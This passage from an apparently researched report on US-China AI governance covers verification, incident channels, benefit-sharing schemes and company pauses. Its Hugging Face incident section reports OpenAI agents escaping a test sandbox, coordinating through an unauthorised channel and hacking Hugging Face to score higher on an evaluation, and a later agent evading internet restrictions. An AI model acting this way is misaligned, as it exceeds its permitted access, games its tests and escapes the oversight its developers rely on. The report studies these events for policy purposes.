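A leading power can pay for much of a verification system and supply many of its experts. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget. The United States also has influence over the companies that make advanced chips, so it could help track new chips and deny them to countries that refused to join. Without such power behind it, an agreement between the two leading states might not last, because other developers could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest one outside the United States and China would do so in perhaps a couple of years.

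These advantages work best against middle powers. American pressure could increase the penalties China faces for cheating, but it could not force China to comply, because China has nuclear weapons. China would need its own reasons to stay in the agreement. One might be that the limits applied to the country most likely to pull far ahead.

The United States would therefore have to accept at least as much inspection as it demanded, and in practice more, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Foreign inspectors would enter their data centres, and some would read training code more advanced than China's. Chinese laboratories already keep up partly by copying American methods, so a leak from inspections could erase much of the remaining American lead. The leak would matter less while the limits held, since nobody could use the stolen methods in a large training run, but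 China would keep what it had learned if the agreement failed.

China would take a different risk, because the United States could use a register of Chinese data centres to choose targets for an attack. Scher and colleagues consider concentrated chips an advantage because they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, but the weaker side may not agree. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about inspectors under the Baruch Plan, under which they would also have had to reveal their resources first. The MIRI draft gives all parties the same 120 days to declare their chips, so on paper no party has to go first.

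The leading power could still go first where it would lose little and could easily reverse the step. It might publish a partial register of its chips or let Chinese experts test an inspection method at a commercial data centre that does no frontier research. It might even pause its largest training runs briefly. Since the lead is about half a year, a pause of a few weeks would shorten it but not end it. A partial register seems a better first step, because the information would remain useful to China after the gesture ended.

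Washington would also have to bind its own companies. The draft would let private owners keep their large data centres, but if the government seized chips from smaller clusters, it might have to compensate the owners. The required legislation has precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

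### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, but they have not agreed to any limit that an inspector could check. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to a summit in Woodside, California. Four people who attended a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 said Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

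The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Negotiators met in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

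Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. Both governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share.

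An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, though it does not limit anything. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Washington would want a quick way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff. China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a government that had launched an attack could use the channel to deny it.

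The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to keep AI always under human control. He had taken a similar position at the September talks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by China's account, he proposed joint efforts against the misuse of AI.

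The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

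As HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* describes it, China's published account of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no pledge about military decisions. Beijing may have agreed to one privately, or Bessent may have read a specific commitment into Xi's general words.

| Subject | What both governments confirm | What only one side has said |
|---|---|---|
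| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | AI should stay out of command and control | – |
| Incidents (September 2026) | They will set up a communication channel | US: they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | They will discuss risks and benefits | US: they expect to exchange methods for testing models before release |
| Military decisions (November 2026) | – | US: humans must always be involved |
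| Wider rules (November 2026) | – | US: there will be "joint guardrails"; China: Xi urged closer coordination to keep AI under human control |

Trump rejects global rules but has promised joint guardrails. These positions are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but would accept a bargain between the two leading countries. The MIRI draft would also put those two countries in charge, though it would limit American companies far more than anything he has endorsed. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent hopes to do, is a more realistic start. Each government could learn what the other considers dangerous, and officials and engineers from both countries would have worked together before anyone tried to negotiate inspections.

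The American lead both helps and hinders these talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. A Chinese government that expects to catch up would want to avoid an agreement that preserved the American lead. The new American limits on renting chips, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, probably strengthened China's suspicion that Washington wants restraint from China more than from itself.

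The next large gathering is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which the United States is hosting with a deliberately reduced agenda, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). AI is one of the three main themes, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes the emphasis as innovation. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. Any new step on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole.

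## Would rivals accept restraint in return for access or a share of control?

Under a verified limit, China would give something up and get only a similar sacrifice by the United States in return. A leading power could offer rivals more by giving them access to its AI systems, a share of the income from them or votes on how they develop. In return, the rivals would forgo frontier programmes of their own or accept limits on them. Researchers call the spreading of access and income *benefit sharing*. Votes go further because they give rivals some control over the technology itself.

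### When accepting beats competing

A rival has to compare the offer with what it could expect from a race. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it first and 2 to the loser. Suppose also that the money and added danger of competing reduce the rival's payoff by 1. If its chance of winning is w, its expected payoff from the race is 10w + 2(1−w) − 1, or 8w + 1.

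If the rival accepts the bargain and the leading power keeps its word, the rival gets S. If the leading power breaks its word, the rival gets nothing, because it no longer has a programme to fall back on. With h as the chance that the leading power keeps its word, the rival does better by accepting if

hS > 8w + 1

The two prizes add up to 12, so an offer of 6 is an equal share and an offer of 4 is a third.

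| Rival's chance of winning the race | Value of competing | Trust needed if offered 4 | Trust needed if offered 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 45% | 30% |
| 25% | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | No amount is enough | 83% |

A country that is far behind can sensibly accept a modest offer from a leader it barely trusts, but a country with an even chance of winning should refuse an offer of a third of the gains even if it trusts the leader completely.

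The form of the offer matters too, because income and finished products are safer to share than chips or training methods. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish sharing the resources that go into AI from sharing access to finished systems or the money they earn. They think a credible promise of income and useful technology could persuade a state to stay out of a risky race. But they also cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and draws in a state that would otherwise not have competed. In the example, if shared technology raised a rival's chance of winning from 10 to 25 percent, the rival would need 75 percent trust, instead of 45 percent, to accept an offer of 4.

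A rival would need less trust if it could resume its programme after a betrayal. Suppose it kept its data centres idle and could get at least the loser's payoff of 2 even if it were betrayed. With a one in four chance of winning and an offer of 4, it would need 50 percent trust instead of 75 percent. However, the leading power would have to accept a greater risk of breakout.

Any such bargain may also last only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI, a simpler deal than exchanging access for restraint. Both countries can be better off cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains. But as compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that the countries can verify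 extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. An exchange of access for restraint would face the same problem, so the leading power might have to keep improving its offer.

### The nuclear precedent

President Eisenhower proposed a bargain of this kind in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and an international agency would oversee the material. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957.

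The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, explicitly offered access in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and all parties promised the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, and required all its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It set no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

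Access to peaceful technology helped India build a bomb. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but international inspectors had no right to check. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise under the treaty. The case still shows that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, a recipient can easily keep the benefits after its promise of peaceful use fails.

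Security guarantees helped stop a nuclear weapons programme in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee's government began secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from the country. Washington pressed Seoul to abandon the purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium, and warned that the alliance was at stake. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant the following year. American troops and the promise of nuclear protection remained. The guarantee was persuasive partly because Washington could threaten to withdraw it.

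The American guarantee to South Korea protected it from North Korea, whereas China would want protection from the United States, which would be making the offer. Ukraine is a closer precedent. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt a similar promise from the United States.

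The NPT also never required either of the two strongest states to go without nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A similar AI treaty would put the United States and China together at the top while all other countries held back. The review also notes the common criticism that such clubs deepen the divide between advanced countries and the rest.

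### Offers of access

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known adaptation of the nuclear bargain. Member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts. They would restrict non-members mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate countries for following the rules, and could include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive these benefits to help design the offer from the beginning, because many of them think nuclear benefit-sharing programmes delivered less than they promised.

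Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more confrontational version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An "entente" of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, deny chips to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its strategy. The remaining adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei has since put more emphasis on slowing the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September 2026, calls for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation.

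The entente would seek the kind of lead that makes a rival consider attacking. In the simple model, it works by lowering the rival's chance of winning until a small offer is enough to secure agreement. That could succeed if the decline were slow or if China believed it could accept good terms early. If China expected to negotiate only after it had lost, it would have to guess what a much stronger coalition would still need to offer.

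Earlier proposals focused more on membership. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) described a joint international project that any country could eventually join, so that states left out of the race could influence AI and share its gains. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would build or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that could not afford their own. Other proposals add a penalty for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify states' compliance with safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let only members run supervised AI infrastructure.

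Offering access could work quite well with middle powers, most of which have little chance of winning a race. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends offering other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. It also supports data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in compute. Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group, similarly promises access, though its terms are vague.

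One objection to trading benefits for restraint is moral. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technology, whether or not they helped create it. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than a century while women died in difficult births. If they are right, a leading power that withheld AI medicine from a country to make it obey would be bargaining with something it already owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not claim that everyone is owed votes or frontier chips, so the leading power could still trade those.

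### Access that the leader can withdraw

A rival offered access wants benefits that the leading power cannot take away, while the leading power wants to be able to withdraw them if the rival cheats. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Dennis and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which a country comes to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services and then faces demands it cannot refuse. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

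Some benefits are easier to withdraw than others. A company can cut off access to an online model in minutes. A rival keeps money it has already received, but the leader can stop future payments. A rival also keeps the chips it has bought, but a fixed stock soon becomes too small to train leading models, so a leader that controls new supplies keeps much of its influence. Open-weight models would be the most convincing gift because the leader can't take them back, but for the same reason they would be the most dangerous if the model could help someone make a weapon.

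American promises of access have not always lasted. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and a second agreement a year later, the United States and Britain promised to cooperate on atomic energy. Under the second, cooperation was to continue after the war until both agreed to end it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recounts how Congress cut Britain off in 1946 with the McMahon Act. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. If a close ally did this after losing access, China would probably want to keep its own AI programme in reserve.

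More recent access rules changed even faster. A week before the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025, the Trump administration had already signalled that it would repeal the rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Foreign aid promises have a poor record too. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

Access that the leader can withdraw offers a major rival little security by itself, because the leader could cut it off when the rival depends on it most. Such access may still satisfy a country with no realistic alternative. It can also support a deal between equals if each has something to withhold, as China does with minerals.

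### How Intelsat shared control

Votes might be more reassuring, since they let a country object before the leader changes the terms. The main historical model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine it in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries, and it worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. A 1962 law created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed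 interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed to build the satellites.

Members invested money and paid to use the network. In return they received service, a share of the profits and free access to the inventions and technical data. Each country's votes depended on its use of international and long domestic telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60 percent of the vote. The rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent.

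The Americans could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed their votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the Americans needed only another 8.5 percent if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

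The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required a new negotiation, and everyone expected the American technical lead to have shrunk by then. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and allowed members to set up separate systems. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables grew in the following decades, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

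MacAskill and Hadshar regard Intelsat as proof that a leader can share control of an important technology and gain by it. The United States could have built the network alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to cooperate. Intelsat is good evidence about relations between a leader and its allies, but weaker evidence about relations with a main rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, but the Soviet Union had little need for an international network, since most of its long-distance communication was domestic. China has much stronger reasons to want its own AI.

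A promise to renegotiate later might also be worth less with AI. Satellites gave nobody the power to ignore a treaty, so the allies could safely wait nine years for more votes. If AI can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controls the early decisions might never have to share control. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would be less willing to give up influence if AI made it more dominant over time.

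### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned the model into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as a tentative sketch that is almost certainly wrong in its details, and he does not plan to develop it further. According to Forethought's overview of the research, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the central idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave daily management to the United States. This would make the project quicker to run and easier for Washington to accept.

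The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are home to essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The table shows how ownership would be divided.

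| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries and companies that join later | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include those about the values that developers give the AI, deployment and the release of model weights.

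The second condition, the requirement to win over five other founders, could be the only restraint on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count in the vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percent, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary includes the second condition, but his draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.

The plan's summary and draft treaty also differ on how strict the ban on outside training would be. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty lets them train models with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much AI research. That threshold is 1,000 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, so the treaty would restrict far less ordinary AI development.

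Physical safeguards would back up the votes, to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Developers would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and using the weights would require at least six of the nine parts. It is unclear whether these safeguards would work. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if this proves technically feasible, and a government that had already copied the working model would no longer need its partners' parts.

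He thinks allies could persuade Washington to join a coalition by forming it first. They could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Such threats sound extreme today, but he expects countries to take greater risks if they believe AGI is close and they could lose all their power.

### Shares in companies

Bostrom's model, *open global investment*, would change much less. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Foreign rivals could invest too, with any one country's stake perhaps capped at 20 percent. Host governments would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

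Bostrom argues that property rights are more dependable than a new treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners if it takes their private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Investors in many countries, including politicians and wealthy families, would also have a personal interest in protecting the companies. The model needs little public money and could start now, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company or Nvidia.

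The protection is weakest in a national security crisis, when China would need it most. Bostrom acknowledges that American law allows the government to freeze foreign assets in such a crisis. The United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese leaders would have to expect the same treatment in a war over Taiwan.

Shares might not bring much control either. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000, and those with more votes might be sold only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a country with 20 percent of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes. The host country would also collect most of the taxes on the company's profits.

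Most of the world's people own few or no shares, so the gains would be very unequal. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so shareholding would spread the gains somewhat more equally than nationalisation.

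### What China would gain by refusing

Each proposal gives China a different role:

| Proposal | China's role | What it would get | What refusal would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente (2024) | Target first, partner later | A share of the benefits once it stopped competing | Chips, and parity with a stronger military coalition |
| Chips for Peace | Left open | AI benefits if admitted | Access to frontier chips and models |
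| Intelsat for AGI | Invited, but not as a founder | Income, frontier chips and a minority vote | All AI-related trade |
| Open global investment | Investor | Profits and perhaps some votes | Little, since it could invest and compete at once |

China would gain a lot by refusing today, because it would keep a programme close to the frontier and avoid depending on the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023, so the gap has not been growing out of reach. The threat of exclusion is also weaker because China is already excluded from so much. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in China, and export controls already limit its access to chips.

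O'Keefe leaves China's membership open but notes that excluding China would seriously weaken the agreement if it builds an independent chip industry. Until then, China has a reason to wait, because it could expect better terms later, while the United States has a reason to offer good terms early, when access to its chips is still valuable.

MacAskill's plan makes the most serious attempt to include China. He assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, but the plan invites it to buy shares and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more willing to join. If China stopped frontier training without joining, it would count as a country in good standing and receive cheap but restricted access to models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent reserved for such countries.

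Half of the 10 percent shared among qualifying countries is divided equally and half by population. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9 percent of the project if every country qualified. Even if it joined and bought the whole 23 percent on sale to later members, it could not block a major decision by itself. The shutdown switches and encrypted weights would belong only to the founders, so China would have to rely on countries such as Japan and Australia to restrain the United States, their main ally.

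Refusing to join might put China at a greater disadvantage once the project began. At the recent fourfold annual growth in compute, a training run 3 times larger than expected would be about 10 months ahead of the trend, and one 10 times larger would be about 20 months ahead. Better security would also give Chinese laboratories less to copy. But in the bargaining model, a larger and faster American lead gives China a motive for preventive attack. If China did not trust the offer, the features meant to make joining attractive could make it more willing to sabotage the project. MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

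With open global investment, China could buy shares and still keep its own programme. The shares would then be a form of insurance for China, and the United States would get no promise of restraint in return. Bostrom says that investment alone would not make rivals stop today, though it might make them hurry less. He thinks they might step back if racing clearly threatened everyone's survival, or if one American company were so far ahead that competing was pointless.

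A bargain with China would probably have to include some control that Washington could not take back. Bostrom describes a possible mechanism in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending signed permission. China could be one of those countries, with the required number set so that it could stop the project only if another country also withheld permission. Washington would be giving its main rival part of a veto over its most valuable technology.

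## Could a leading company play the role?

Under the plans for shared ownership, companies would build AGI on terms that governments had agreed. For now, companies set most of the terms themselves. A leading developer decides when to train its next model, whether to release it and who may use it, and foreign governments have no say.

### What a company can and cannot do

A leading developer can slow its research or keep a dangerous model to itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, apart from a preview in April. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

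A leading company can also choose its customers, so one that wanted to keep rival states evenly matched could supply both sides. Nvidia has come closest to doing this, but its sales to China have depended on both the US and Chinese governments.

Sharing safety methods is less contentious, since it can help a rival avoid accidents without doing much to help it catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that good practices will spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is his own account. The method also depends on engineers choosing between the two employers, and probably few are choosing between Anthropic and a Chinese laboratory.

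Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He adds that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

A company has no territory or army. Its data centres are in countries that may regulate them, seize them or, as Amazon found in the Gulf, fail to protect them. It cannot sign a treaty, impose sanctions or retaliate if a foreign laboratory cheats. It can promise only its own restraint, which does not stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

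### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the first developer of very powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else. Such a step is called a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to move humanity onto a safer path. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that a careful developer achieves little by finishing first if a careless one can destroy the world six months later. His example of a pivotal act was an AI that would "burn all GPUs". He thought no weaker act would be enough, and that limits on an AI's powers would not make it safe if it could still do something so drastic.

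In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agreed about the danger but concluded that nobody should plan such an act. If a laboratory intended to destroy everyone's chips, others would fear that it might ruin the world by mistake, and they would rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether those employees might one day use the AI against the company.

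Critch preferred a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies would each carry out part of the change. He imagined a much more secure internet, with devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would still have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter asked what an American system would do if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

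Both objections are sound. Critch's fits the bargaining model, since a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to act first. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, dividing the work among many institutions does not remove the need for coercion. Later proposals, such as MAIM and the draft treaty that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025, would leave coercion to governments.

### Early promises to hold back

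In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, makes pausing depend on holding a significant lead over competitors.

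In theory these two rules fit together, since a company far ahead could pause and a company behind would help it instead of overtaking it. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause. OpenAI would also have to concede that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, which it does not appear to have done. The charter did not exclude foreign projects, but helping a Chinese laboratory build AGI would probably break American export law.

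*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that does not depend on who is ahead. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after studying the danger and putting safeguards in place.

### The Hugging Face incident

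In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

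OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety by 18 August. The pause lasted just over two weeks, though OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after less severe incidents of its own.

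In late September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got round its internet restrictions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the new model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame.

These decisions show that a leading developer will give up time and even a product. They are weaker evidence that it would do so to reassure a rival, because both companies were responding to failures in their own systems. Each also decided for itself when to resume. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic had warned in June that a pause by one company would have limited impact and mainly change who was in the lead. It also said that a wider pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start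 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Many of the people who build these systems want the option of a wider slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, nearly all of which are American, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

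### Who matched whom

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

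The table shows how other companies responded, drawing mainly on The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

| Company | Response | Matching commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis agreed on a slower pace | None reported |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | None reported |
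| Microsoft | Satya Nadella supported independent auditors | None reported |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary | None reported, though Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns |
| Chinese developers | – | None reported |

OpenAI therefore matched the promise of openness, but nobody promised to slow down by a specific amount. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. No developer outside the United States appears to have matched either company. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

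Critics suspected that the leading companies were protecting their position. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. The suspicion is more plausible when a leader proposes a limit on everyone, which may preserve its lead, than when it delays its own model and loses ground to competitors.

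Chinese state media had a similar complaint about the United States. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The complaint had some grounds, because Amodei proposed restraint while also wanting China to fall further behind. He opposed an American slowdown that left Chinese laboratories free to keep advancing, and he wanted tighter controls on chips. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

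### A limit that companies could share

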